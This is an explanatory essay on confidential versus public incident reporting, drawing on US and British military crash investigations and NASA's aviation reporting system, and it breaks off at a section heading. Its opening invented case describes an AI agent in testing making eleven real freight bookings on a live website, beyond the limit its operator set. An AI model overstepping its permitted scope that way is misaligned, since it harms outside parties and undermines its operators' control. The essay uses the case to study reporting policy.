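# Making AI Incident Disclosure Credible While Encouraging Honest Internal Reporting

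## Why does confidentiality help investigators and worry the public?

AI incident reporting means recording events in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit its operator had set, and passing the record to people who can act on it. Those people may work at the company that built the system, a government agency, or another company that runs similar systems. Aviation, medicine and the armed forces have collected reports on their own failures for decades, and each has had to decide who else may see what a witness tells an investigator. Confidentiality tends to encourage witnesses to give fuller accounts, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them.

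### An invented case

An engineer at an AI company is checking a test of an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The agent was supposed to practise booking freight on a copy of a shipping firm's website, but the engineer sees in the logs that it has made eleven bookings on the real one. The engineer stops the test and opens an incident report.

Some of what she could write is beyond dispute because the logs record it, such as the time of each booking and the moment she cut off the agent's access. She also knows things that can't be learned from the logs. On Wednesday she dismissed an automatic alert about odd traffic from the same test as a false alarm, as she had dismissed dozens before it. Two months earlier a colleague had proposed separating tests from the internet more strictly, and their manager put the work off until after a product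 launch. She suspects the whole team has stopped reading the alerts closely.

A four-line report with only the log entries would be accurate. The longer version would help the company far more, because it includes the ignored alerts and the postponed work, which the company can change. But other people could use it for their own purposes. Her manager, who writes her performance review, would find his own decision in it. The company's lawyers have to determine whether the law requires notifying the government, and they will wonder how her sentence about Wednesday would sound in court. A regulator might count the deadline for that notice from Wednesday and find the company late. If the bookings pushed real cargo off a ship, the cargo's owner could sue and use the colleague's proposal as evidence. A reporter could write a story about a company that ignored a warning.

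Hoefer (2026) describes the same dilemma in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. A candid report may state what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time. These details help prevent the next incident, but they could be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor.

Companies depend partly on people to report AI incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. What those people choose to write down limits what others can learn later. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the route into a public incident database as a series of filters: someone has to detect the harm, recognize it as an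 AI failure, make a record that survives, and get the record to a person who reports it. If the engineer who writes the record leaves out an event, a later disclosure rule will not restore it.

### Incidents and near misses

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit set for it. The eleven bookings count as an incident even if the shipping firm cancelled them before any cargo moved, because the agent had crossed a limit its operator set. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If the engineer had noticed that the test machine was connected to the real website and stopped the run before the first booking, she would have had a near miss to report.

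Definitions of an AI incident vary considerably. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a document from three US agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses the term "control incident". It means that an agent took significant uninstructed actions that compromised its operator's limits or oversight, whether or not anyone outside was affected. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection, also includes events that nearly caused harm.

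Medicine has a finer division that helps classify the engineer's case. The World Health Organization's technical report *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) gives the example of a nurse who connects a unit of blood to the wrong patient's line. If someone notices before the transfusion starts, that is a near miss. If the patient receives the blood and it happens to be compatible, it is a "no harm incident". The freight bookings resemble the second event because nothing stopped the failure before it took effect, and only luck determined the consequences.

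Near misses matter to investigators partly because they are so common. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 percent did major harm. Near misses are also easier to admit. Leape and Abookire (2005), in *WHO Draft Guidelines for Adverse Event Reporting and Learning Systems*, observe that because nobody was hurt, the person reporting a near miss does not risk blame or litigation, and may even deserve praise for catching the error. They also caution that nobody has proved the common assumption that near misses and harmful events have the same underlying causes.

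### What the engineer could be promised

If the company or a government wants the longer version of her report, the simplest thing it can offer is to protect her name. The recipient of a confidential report may know who sent it but must not reveal the name, so someone can still call her and ask why she dismissed the alert. An anonymous report hides the name from the recipient too. Wei and Heim note that anonymous reports may be less reliable and can make follow-up difficult or impossible, and that the fear of being identified persists even in anonymous systems.

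After a report arrives, the recipient de-identifies it by removing names and details that would show who reported or which organization was involved. This works better in a large industry than in a small one. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so a mention of freight bookings might be enough to identify the one involved.

Legal protections determine what a court or regulator may do with an incident reporter's words, whether or not her name is hidden. People often confuse these protections with one another.

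| Protection | What it does | What it leaves open in the engineer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Safety privilege | Keeps confidential statements and analysis from a safety investigation out of other proceedings and away from the public | The cargo's owner can still try to prove the case from the logs |
| Use restriction | Lets people see the information but bars a stated use, such as punishment or a lawsuit | Uses that the rule does not mention |
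| Immunity | Shields a person from a penalty for the conduct itself, whatever the evidence | The public may still read her statement |
| Safe harbor | Gives legal protection to those who report on stated conditions, such as a deadline | She loses the protection if she misses the deadline |

Real systems mix these protections. WHO notes that in some jurisdictions incident data and investigation reports are "immune from disclosure to courts", which is a privilege in the table's terms, despite the word "immune". The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works under a use restriction. Wei and Heim explain that, with certain exceptions, it cannot use reports to the country's main confidential aviation system to take action against the people who sent them. For AI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends trying safe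 harbors for companies that report early and candidly.

How far any of these protections should reach depends on the distinction between the factual record, which is the logs, data, physical evidence and sequence of events, and analysis, which is opinion about why the events happened. WHO gives an example from aviation: flight data will show that a plane broke its altitude limit but will not always show why, so investigators have to learn the reason from further enquiry or the crew's confidential reports. Similarly, the engineer's logs are part of the factual record, while her suspicion about the team's habits is analysis. A privilege that covered only her statement would still let the shipping firm learn what an AI agent did on its website, but if it also covered the logs, the firm might never find out.

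Just culture is a policy of not punishing honest mistakes while still punishing recklessness and deliberate violations. Dismissing one alert after dozens of false ones looks like an honest mistake. Switching off all the alerts to get home early, knowing the danger, would be reckless, and deleting Friday's logs would be a deliberate violation. Somebody has to decide which category an act falls into, usually after the report is in, so the engineer must trust that person's judgment before she writes anything. Her employer's policy can protect her job, but it does not bind the cargo's owner or a newspaper, and it does not protect her from a subpoena. This is one reason legal protections exist alongside it.

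### Learning and accountability

Organizations collect reports for two main purposes, learning and accountability. Learning means finding out what went wrong so that it does not happen again, there or elsewhere. Accountability means holding those responsible to a standard, through orders to fix the problem, penalties or public exposure.

Leape and Abookire place medical reporting systems on a spectrum between learning and accountability. Learning systems are usually voluntary, accept reports of a wide range of events, and work best when reports are confidential. Accountability systems usually require organizations to report a short list of serious events, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body, and enforce the requirement with citations or penalties.

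An investigator trying to learn from the incident needs to know that the alert was dismissed and the work was postponed, but can manage without the engineer's name. An official trying to assign responsibility needs to know who did these things and when. If the engineer expects the official to read her report, she has a reason to withhold details the investigator needs. Organizations can have the same reason to withhold information. Leape and Abookire report that hospitals often saw accountability systems as "all risk and no gain", that such systems typically received relatively few reports, and that the threat of sanctions could make hospitals reluctant to report events they could conceal. The last point matters most for AI companies, because a test on a company's own computers may leave no trace that an outsider would find.

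Accountability also has benefits. Wei and Heim cite a study which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1 percent on average, possibly because the duty deterred careless practices. Accountability also supports public confidence because, according to Leape and Abookire, knowing that a government agency is watching helps maintain trust.

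Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They conclude that systems serving both learning and accountability are rare, because the two purposes often call for opposite design choices, and they suggest building several systems with one purpose each. For the claim that such systems are rare, they cite two earlier works, including the WHO guidelines, rather than a count from their own review. In those guidelines, Leape and Abookire also say that most systems focus on one aim, but they think a single system could balance both, and they argue that accountability systems should also produce learning.

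*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes the European Union's regulation on aviation occurrences as combining mandatory and voluntary reporting with just culture and compulsory de-identification. So a law can require people to report without setting out to punish them for what they report. The conflict is sharpest when the person required to report will also suffer the consequences of doing so.

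AI policy groups already disagree about whether companies should be required to report near misses. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, argues that voluntary channels generally suit near misses better, and that overly broad mandatory rules could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to include near misses. The Forum's members would have to comply with such a requirement, so they have a stake in the outcome, but the hospitals' experience with sanctions gives their concern some support.

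### Concealment, and the suspicion of it

Reporting can fail in two ways, and the remedies differ. In the first, someone conceals information that others need. The engineer may leave out Wednesday, her manager may cut the paragraph about the postponed work, or the company may decide that the event falls just outside the legal definition. Wei and Heim collect examples from other industries. When US regulators investigated possible safety defects in cars, manufacturers denied the defects and gave misleading answers, and one later recalled vehicles for the problem it had denied. Some states exempted encrypted data from their breach notification laws, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Firms that fear lawsuits may also deliberately keep fewer records, before there is anything to hide.

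In the second failure, outsiders believe that someone has hidden something important when no one has. Suppose the engineer writes the longer version under a promise of confidentiality. The company repairs its alerts, tells the shipping firm everything it needs to know, and publishes three accurate paragraphs without her statement. The public sees three paragraphs, a sealed file, and a company with an obvious motive to keep bad news in it, so people can't distinguish this case from one in which the file is damning.

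Outsiders have some reason to assume the worst, since AI companies largely decide for themselves how, when and what to disclose (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, their victims and government evaluators. People also want to see what investigators find. In surveys that Leape and Abookire cite, 62 to 73 percent of Americans thought healthcare providers should have to publish the findings of investigations into serious medical injuries. Mistaken suspicion also does harm, because if the public cannot tell an honest company from a dishonest one, the honest company's managers will notice that it gains nothing from honesty.

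Fixing one failure can easily worsen the other. Suppose the company tackles concealment first by promising that only its safety team will read what staff write. The engineer tells the whole story and the alerts get fixed, but outsiders are not allowed to see the most informative document about the incident. If the company's lawyers later stretch the promise to cover the logs, it becomes a way to hide the facts as well as protect witnesses, and nobody outside can tell when this happened.

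Suppose a legislature tries to end the suspicion by making companies publish every incident report in full. The engineer's long version is the first to appear. The cargo's owner quotes it in a lawsuit, and newspapers print the engineer's name. An engineer at a second company follows the coverage. When an agent crosses a limit there some months later, she writes a report that the public can read in full, but it is only four lines long and covers only what the logs show.

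## How do militaries investigate accidents under privilege, and has the public believed them?

The US Air Force deals with the engineer's dilemma by investigating every serious crash twice. One board promises witnesses confidentiality and reports to the service, while a second board, with different members, reports to the public and makes no such promise. Both study the same wreckage and usually question the same people. In principle, witnesses tell the first board more, and outsiders still get an account they can read. Some proposals for AI incidents copy this arrangement. But outsiders can't check the first board's work, and some don't trust it.

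### One crash, two investigations

On October 9, 1973, the engine of an Air Force F-106B jet failed in flight. The pilot, Captain Richard Hoover, suffered severe injuries when he ejected. Two companies later went to court to learn what he had told investigators. The U.S. Supreme Court described the Air Force's two investigations of the accident when it decided the companies' case in 1984.

Hoover gave one statement to a safety investigation, whose only purpose was to prevent further accidents. Witnesses did not take an oath, and investigators assured them that nobody would use their statements for anything else. The airman who had rigged and maintained Hoover's parachute equipment gave a statement on the same terms. The other investigation, which the Air Force then called a collateral investigation, preserved evidence for lawsuits, disciplinary action and all other purposes. Its witnesses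 testified under oath, and anyone could read the record. Accident Investigation Boards now conduct this second type of investigation.

Air Combat Command's *Air Force Safety and Mishap Investigations* (2025) describes the current procedure at one of the Air Force's major commands, which has about 1,050 aircraft. A crash is Class A, the most serious category, if it kills or permanently and totally disables someone, destroys an aircraft, or causes at least $2.5 million in damage. Within days the command assembles a Safety Investigation Board of officers, enlisted airmen and technical experts under a senior officer. The board normally spends the first week to ten days collecting facts at the crash site and interviewing witnesses, and the next two weeks working out its findings and recommendations. It can name a cause without meeting a heavy burden of proof. After about thirty days it presents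 its conclusions to the command, which may accept them or order more investigation.

The safety board writes its report in two parts: a purely factual part, and a privileged part that contains the confidential testimony and a record of the board's deliberations. The Accident Investigation Board receives only the factual part, copies all of it into its own report, and publishes that report.

The accident board must also question witnesses itself. Samuel Alito, then a government lawyer and now a Supreme Court justice, described the process at the Court's oral argument in *United States, Petitioner v. Weber Aircraft Corporation, et al* (1984). The safety board gets first access to witnesses and physical evidence. It gives the accident board a list of the people it interviewed, and the accident board must question them as soon as possible after the safety board releases them. In some cases, witnesses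 could reread their own confidential statements before they testified, but the accident board could not read those statements.

| Material | Accident board | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Wreckage findings, photographs, maintenance records | Receives them from the safety board | Can read them unless they are classified |
| Names of the safety board's witnesses | Receives a list | Can usually get them |
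| Confidential statements to the safety board | Does not see them | Does not see them |
| Safety board's findings on cause and its recommendations | Does not see them | Does not see them |
| Sworn testimony to the accident board | Takes it | Can read it |
| Accident board's opinion on cause | Writes it | Can read it |

So the public gets the facts and one board's opinion on the cause of the crash, but does not learn whether the other board, which heard the franker testimony, disagreed.

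### What the promise covers

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Protection of Safety Information*, a training course for accident investigators, lists the Defense Department's limits on promising witnesses confidentiality. Only the senior member of a safety board may make the promise, and only when a witness needs it to cooperate frankly. The senior member must make the promise explicitly and record having done so. It covers what the witness tells the safety investigator. If the witness tells a friend or the accident board the same thing, that second account is not protected.

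The Navy and Marine Corps rules in the course forbid using privileged information to punish anyone or to make any other decision that affects an individual's interests. They also forbid using it to decide whether an injury happened in the line of duty, to establish that the government owes money for damaged property, or to support another investigation of the same accident. Service members who disclose privileged information without authority commit a crime. The Air Force similarly protects airmen who speak under a promise of confidentiality from any adverse personnel action based on what they said, according to the Air Force Safety Center's *DAF Safety announces updated guidance for maintenance NDAs*.

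If Marine Corps safety investigators find evidence of a crime, they stop investigating, give the factual evidence to the legal investigators, and send the privileged material to the Naval Safety Center, where it stays out of the criminal case. The Naval Criminal Investigative Service may keep the physical evidence, but it has to do its own interviews. According to the course, commands sometimes suspend safety investigations because they misunderstand these rules, which delays repairs that other crews may need.

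Witnesses have good reason to think about prosecution. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Flying Safety* (1996) reported that two Air Force mechanics were standing trial for negligent homicide after an F-15 pilot died in May 1995. Officials said one had incorrectly installed two flight-control rods and alleged the other had missed the mistake at inspection. A safety privilege would not stop prosecutors from using the rods and the maintenance records against such a mechanic.

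Even the promise to keep statements sealed had an exception when Hoover crashed. The Air Force's 1973 regulation noted that federal law entitled a court-martial defendant who obtained a court order to all earlier statements, including unsworn ones, by any witness who testified against him. A mechanic who spoke frankly about a colleague therefore could not be certain that the colleague would never read his statement.

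### The legal basis

Judges created the safety privilege before Congress legislated on accident reports. The leading case is *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Machin was the only survivor of a B-25 bomber that crashed near Denver in 1956. He remembered a propeller spinning too fast, sued the company that made the propeller assemblies, and subpoenaed the Air Force's investigation report to prove his case.

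The court let the Air Force withhold most of the report. The judges held that a report is privileged if investigators obtained it largely through promises of confidentiality and disclosing it would hamper an important government program. The privilege covered testimony from private parties who had taken part in the investigation, conclusions based on that testimony, and the Air Force's policy deliberations. It did not cover the findings of Air Force mechanics who had examined the wreckage. The judges reasoned that the mechanics would write the same report whether or not a court might read it.

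The Air Force then offered Machin the mechanics' reports with all opinion and speculation removed. The judges rejected the offer as too narrow because Machin was entitled to know if a mechanic thought the manufacturer had been negligent. They also ruled that a trial judge, rather than the Secretary of the Air Force, would decide which passages were privileged, and ordered the Secretary to give that judge the complete reports.

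Under *Machin*, a disinterested mechanic's opinion can be public and a fact can be secret if a witness revealed it under a promise of confidentiality, so the privilege does not separate facts from opinions as the two-part report might suggest. Twenty years later Justice Harry Blackmun asked Alito why Captain Hoover's statement deserved more protection than a mechanic's when both worked for the Air Force. Alito answered that Hoover had been in the accident and had a good deal to gain or lose from what he said. The companies' lawyer replied that mechanics also have to look for installation and maintenance errors, and presumably received the same promises. On Alito's reasoning, the engineer's account of the alert she dismissed on Wednesday would be privileged, but a report by a colleague who had no part in the test and only read the logs would not.

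Weber Aircraft and Mills Manufacturing wanted that statement because Hoover had sued them and other firms over the design and manufacture of his ejection equipment. The Air Force gave them the whole collateral record and the factual parts of the safety report, but withheld the statements by Hoover and the parachute rigger. *Machin* prevented the companies from getting the statements through the usual pretrial process for obtaining evidence, so they filed requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which obliges federal agencies to release records unless one of nine exemptions applies. An appeals court ordered the Air Force to release the factual portions of the two statements.

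The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It held that confidential statements to military crash investigators fall under the Act's fifth exemption, which covers internal memorandums that an opponent in a lawsuit could not obtain. Otherwise, anyone who lost an argument over privilege could get the same statements by filing an information request.

The services now claim somewhat more from this decision than it contains. The Air Force Safety Center describes privileged safety information as "U.S. Supreme Court-recognized", and the Marine Corps course teaches that the case made the privilege apply nationwide. The Supreme Court did call the *Machin* privilege "well settled". But the companies had conceded that *Machin* covered the statements, so in a footnote the justices assumed "without deciding" that the material was privileged. They ruled on the Freedom of Information Act and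 did not examine whether the privilege itself was justified.

In 1992, Congress passed a law governing the public half of the system. *Treatment of reports of aircraft accident investigations*, section 2254 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, covers accident investigations and expressly excludes safety investigations. On request, a military department must release unclassified tapes, scientific reports and other factual information before the final report, if the final report would include them and early release would not undermine the investigators or national security. The final report must give the investigators' opinion on the cause. If they lack the evidence to form one, they must describe any factors they believe contributed substantially.

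The same section bars any court from considering the investigators' opinion on cause as evidence in a civil or criminal case arising from the accident, or as an admission of liability. In the terms of the earlier table, the safety board's opinions have a privilege and the accident board's have a use restriction. A pilot's widow can read why the accident board thinks her husband died, but if she sues the manufacturer, she has to prove the cause from the underlying facts.

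### Does the promise make witnesses more candid?

For decades the military officials who run the system have defended the privilege by predicting that witnesses would hold back without it. In Machin's case the Air Force's Inspector General told the court that testimony would often be less than fully factual without a promise of confidentiality. He added that technicians from aviation companies could hardly be expected to blame their employers in a report that someone could use to sue those companies. In the Weber case a general who commanded the Air Force's safety center called the privilege the foundation of its flight safety program.

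The Air Force lost 665 aircraft and 781 lives in accidents in 1950, and 83 aircraft and 77 lives in 1979, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's brief in *United States of America, Petitioner v. Weber Aircraft Corporation, et al*. The Air Force attributed the improvement directly to its safety program. But the figures do not account for how much the service flew each year, or for better aircraft and training, and confidential statements were only one part of the program.

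Alito offered the justices more direct evidence. He told them that since *Machin*, Air Force safety investigators had compared, in "hundreds of cases", the two statements that the same witness gave about the same accident. He said the confidential statement often contained valuable information that the witness had not given to the accident board. Alito called the accident investigation a sort of control group and said it showed the effect "with almost scientific precision".

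Some justices were skeptical. William Rehnquist found it odd that witnesses would tell more to the board that had not put them under oath. Chief Justice Warren Burger wondered whether one board simply asked better questions, and John Paul Stevens suggested that an accident board starting over might miss some subjects. Alito replied that both boards had experienced officers and access to the same expertise, and that people naturally protect themselves when someone might use their words against them.

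His comparison supports the claim, because each witness serves as his own control. But the Air Force made the comparison itself, and Alito gave no figure for how often the statements differed or by how much. The two investigations also differed in more than confidentiality. The accident board came second, put witnesses under oath and advised them of their rights. A witness who had already told the safety investigators everything may have felt free to tell the accident board less, because the people who could fix the aircraft had what they needed. If there had been only a single, public investigation, he might have told it more than he told the accident board. In that case the gap between the two statements would exaggerate the effect of the promise of confidentiality.

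The government argued in its brief that it did not have to prove a sound empirical basis for the privilege, and that common sense and the officers' affidavits were enough. It quoted an earlier appeals court decision that gave two persuasive but hypothetical examples: a crew chief who thinks the pilot was unwell but isn't confident enough to swear to it, and one who remembers forgetting to secure a part.

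Weber Aircraft's counterexample was the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates civilian crashes without a privilege for witness statements. The government answered that the NTSB can compel testimony, whereas military safety boards have no subpoena power. That is a better reason to protect a manufacturer's employee than an airman, whom the Air Force can order to testify. The U.S. Air Force's *Participation in a Military or Civil Aircraft Accident Safety Investigation* (2004), an instruction issued jointly with the other services, accepts that the NTSB's experience "has established the validity of its method". So the case that military investigators need the privilege rests largely on the services' own assertion, supported by one comparison they carried out themselves.

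### Reynolds and the report that stayed secret

The most famous fight over a US military accident report involved a different rule. In *US v Reynolds*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1953, the widows of three civilians sued over the October 1948 crash of a bomber near Waycross, Georgia. The plane had been testing secret electronic equipment when an engine caught fire. The widows asked for the accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members, and the Air Force refused.

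The government won *Reynolds* by invoking the state-secrets privilege, which protects military secrets regardless of who supplied them or what anyone promised. Safety privilege protects a source's willingness to talk, even when the statement contains no military secrets. This difference affects whether a judge can check the claim of privilege by reading the report. The Supreme Court did not make the Air Force show the *Reynolds* report to a judge. In *Machin*, the D.C. Circuit noted that ruling but required the Air Force to show a judge a mechanic's report about a propeller, because the judge could read it without substantial harm.

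The Air Force eventually declassified the Reynolds report, and in 2000 the daughter of one of the dead civilians obtained a copy. It contained no technical description of the secret equipment, but it showed that the Air Force had not made engine modifications that its own orders required to reduce the risk of fire. The families went back to court alleging fraud and lost in 2005, when a federal appeals court accepted that details about the bomber and its mission could have been sensitive in the early 1950s. Even so, the report contained facts that would have helped the widows and embarrassed the Air Force. Families who know this history have reason to be suspicious when an officer withholds an accident report under any privilege.

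### The Diehl charges

The most serious accusation against the safety boards came from Alan Diehl, a former official at the Air Force Safety Center. In 1994, three Air Force disasters killed 53 people: a collision at Pope Air Force Base in North Carolina, the mistaken shooting down of two US Army helicopters over Iraq, and the crash of a B-52 near Fairchild Air Force Base in Washington State. Diehl then wrote to the Defense Secretary and members of Congress. As Air & Space Forces Magazine recounted two years later, he charged that the boards lacked independence and expertise, and that this had compromised as many as thirty crash investigations.

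Three reviews followed, by an Air Force panel, Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), and the Pentagon's inspector general. The Air Force's chief of safety, Brigadier General Orin Godsey, stressed that flying had become safer, and the GAO agreed. Class A accidents in the Air Force had fallen from 99 in fiscal year 1975 to 32 in fiscal year 1995, and the rate per 100,000 flying hours had roughly halved. These figures were evidence against the public's fear that Air Force flying was getting more dangerous, but they had little bearing on Diehl's charge, since commanders can interfere with particular investigations even as accidents become rarer.

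The panel's findings on independence gave Diehl some support. The panel reported that views of the investigations were generally positive, but that "too many service members" believed outside factors occasionally drove the results. A significant portion of those who believed this had taken part in safety boards.

The rules gave people grounds for distrust. The commander of a numbered air force, a large grouping of units, could convene a safety board, choose its members from his own organization, and change the wording of its report before release. William Beusse of the GAO observed that no record of the original would then exist. Privilege made such changes harder to detect because outsiders could not read even the final report, so it could protect the commander as well as a mechanic who was afraid to speak.

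The Air Force moved the power to convene a board up to the commander of a major command, who could agree with the report, add comments or order more investigation, but could no longer edit it. The Safety Center gained thirty days to review each report. Godsey said the center had reopened two investigations during his tenure after letters alleged that boards had missed relevant information. A Safety Center representative also got a vote on every Class A board, and board presidents had to pass a course.

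The panel rejected a fully independent investigator modeled on the NTSB, arguing that second-guessing the chain of command could harm combat readiness. Godsey called it "really insulting" to imply that a four-star general would want to cover up the cause of an accident. But the old rules had relied on the same confidence in commanders' integrity, and the Air Force had just replaced them partly because they looked bad.

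Congress dealt with the public boards separately in a 1996 law, now section 2255 of the U.S. Code, which requires most members of a Class A accident board to come from outside the unit that had the accident. The head of a military department can waive the requirement if it isn't practicable and the board will stay independent. Until Congress repealed the requirement in 2003, the department head also had to notify lawmakers of each waiver and explain it.

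### The maintainers' agreements

In 2024 the Air Force began sharing its safety boards' findings with more people, and critics accused it of secrecy. Aircrew had attended privileged safety briefings for years, but maintainers (aircraft mechanics) had received them only occasionally. According to Air Force Times' *Air Force maintainers will learn more about mishaps but can't share it* (2024), the service began regular briefings for maintainers in August and required those attending to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The plan became public on September 30, when an unofficial Facebook page posted an internal email telling maintainers to sign by October 11. According to the email, a two-year spike in maintenance-related accidents had cost more than $79 million.

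Steven Mayne, a retired airman who runs the page, often published photographs of accidents before the Air Force announced them. He feared that the agreements would discourage people from making accidents public. Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokeswoman, replied that nobody had to sign, but that those who refused would miss the briefings and be less equipped to prevent accidents. She said that similar briefings for aircrew had reduced accidents and saved lives, and that the service could not find root causes quickly without confidentiality.

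The Air Force had a fair point about access, because the nondisclosure agreements let maintainers hear findings that few of them had heard before. One crew chief told the Air & Space Forces Association's magazine that the training could help people see how several small mistakes combine to cause a crash (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Air Force to Help Maintainers Better Understand Mishaps*). The service's safety chief insisted that the plan would not change how open the Air Force was about accidents and that accident boards would go on publishing their reports (Roza, 2024, *Air Force Safety Czar Says New NDA Plan ‘Really Is Protecting’ Airmen*).

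Yet the episode also showed that the privilege extended far beyond witness statements. It covers the factors, findings, causes and recommendations in a safety report, so before the change most maintainers could not see the lessons about maintenance. The Mobility Forum's *What Every Aircraft Maintainer Needs to Know* (2025), an article in a military safety magazine, says that every maintainer should have this information and identifies the restrictions on access as the problem. A recommendation to inspect a certain bolt more often, for example, can be shared without revealing who forgot to tighten it.

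Mayne's worry is harder to dismiss than the Air Force suggested. Photographs of damaged aircraft are ordinarily factual material, which the privilege does not cover, but a mechanic who has just signed a legal agreement may not want to risk sharing one. The magazine asked the Air Force for a copy of the agreement and asked whether the service also hoped to reduce the number of photographs online, but got no immediate reply to either request.

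### Families, Congress and the Osprey

*To See Crash Info, Air Force Maintainers Must Now Sign Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a Military.com article, noted that members of Congress, service members and military families had already raised concerns about safety and transparency in the Osprey program when the agreements were introduced. The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. A CV-22, the Air Force version, crashed off Japan in late 2023 and killed eight airmen. Military.com reviewed internal safety documents and found warning signs of the same mechanical failure going back a decade. Dan Grazier, a former Marine captain at the Stimson Center, a think tank, told the outlet that the agreements fit "a pattern of excess secrecy" at the Pentagon.

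The Osprey warnings are a hard test for the two-board system. Families want to know whether the service had seen the problem before and what it did about it. That may matter more to them than anything a surviving witness said in confidence. If that history appears only in internal safety files, the public accident report can be accurate about the crash and still leave the history out. When reporters reveal it, families have reason to wonder what else the files contain.

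In 1998, Congress ordered the Defense Department to write uniform procedures for giving families periodic updates on the progress of accident investigations. The law does not give families access to the privileged report. Members of Congress do not have free access either. The U.S. Marine Corps course directs their requests, and those from federal agencies outside the Defense Department, to the Naval Safety Center's lawyers. An auditor who wants to know whether the boards do honest work therefore has to start by asking the organization that keeps their files.

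Since 2011, federal law has also let the Defense Secretary exempt the military's routine flight-monitoring files, including raw data, from the Freedom of Information Act. The Secretary must find that the information is sensitive and that the public interest in disclosure does not outweigh keeping it secret. The Secretary must also put the reasons in writing and give them to anyone who asks, so the public can learn what is withheld and why.

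### Britain's Service Inquiries

Britain's armed forces have given investigators more independence than the US Air Force does, but witnesses less protection. Since the Diehl affair, commanders of US major commands have continued to choose their own safety boards. In Britain, a formal military investigation into a death, serious injury or other grave event is called a Service Inquiry. The main authority for convening safety-related inquiries is the Defence Safety Authority, which is independent of the army, navy and air force and answers to the Defence Secretary. The Defence Safety Authority (2022) explained in a consultation that panel members come under its director general's command for the length of the inquiry so that their own service cannot easily influence them. They are still all military personnel or government employees.

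Witnesses in British military accident inquiries testify under oath. Courts and commanding officers cannot admit this testimony as evidence against the witness, except in a perjury case. But the police and the Health and Safety Executive, which enforces workplace safety law, can seize the evidence and use it to guide their own investigations. Detectives could, for example, use a mechanic's admission to decide which bolt to examine and whom to interview next.

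In 2022 the Defence Ministry proposed closing this gap for inquiries that the Authority convenes. The proposal would make it an offence to disclose witnesses' names, their statements, medical records or investigators' notes without a court order. The first part of each report would be public where security allowed, and the second part, containing the evidence, would stay closed. Witnesses could have copies of their own statements and cooperate with any other investigation. The ministry also argued that allies might refuse to share safety findings with a country that could not keep them confidential.

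In support, the consultation quoted a British judge who had refused to give police the statements that a pilot made to civilian air accident investigators. He predicted that releasing them would have "a serious and obvious 'chilling effect'" on future witnesses. As in the American cases, this was a judge's expectation, and the consultation cited no figures on how many witnesses had held back from Service Inquiries under the existing rules.

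The British proposal would protect some material that the American accident board publishes. The ministry's list included technical analysis commissioned by the inquiry, although the ministry expected to share the factual test results in most circumstances. It was also considering whether to cover cockpit voice recorders and flight data recorders. The High Court could still order disclosure if it found that the interests of justice outweighed any harm to the investigation, to later ones or to relations with another country.

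The change would most affect coroners, who hold public investigations into unexplained deaths. They can currently require people to produce documents, and the ministry acknowledged that its plan could seem to interfere with that power. A coroner investigating a soldier's death might first have to apply to the High Court for the inquiry's evidence. The soldier's family would then wait longer for an answer, and the local authority would pay for the litigation.

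## Why do pilots report their own mistakes, and what becomes of the reports?

When a military aircraft crashes, the service that flew it usually runs both the confidential and the public investigation. In US civil aviation, NASA collects confidential reports of mistakes, and a separate agency, the NTSB, investigates crashes and publishes the evidence. The FAA, which regulates flying and can suspend a pilot's license, has promised not to use the reports NASA collects against the people who send them. Pilots, controllers and mechanics have sent NASA more than two million reports on these terms. But after an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, investigators found years of warnings in data that aviation officials already had.

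### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone aboard. Six weeks earlier, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline, which NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* identifies as United, warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

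The FAA started a voluntary reporting program on April 30, 1975, and at first ran it alone. A pilot who reported straying from an assigned altitude would have been reporting it to the agency that could suspend his license for it. Within four months, the FAA signed an agreement to let NASA receive and analyze the reports instead. The FAA's current policy, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), explains that NASA could protect the identity of everyone involved, so more people would report.

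NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System on April 15, 1976. The agency had researchers who studied human error, and it did not enforce aviation rules or investigate crashes. The system's analysts are active or retired pilots and retired controllers and mechanics, and NASA does not let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA, airlines or similar organizations. This makes NASA an independent custodian of the reports in nearly every respect, although the FAA pays for the system.

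### What happens to a report

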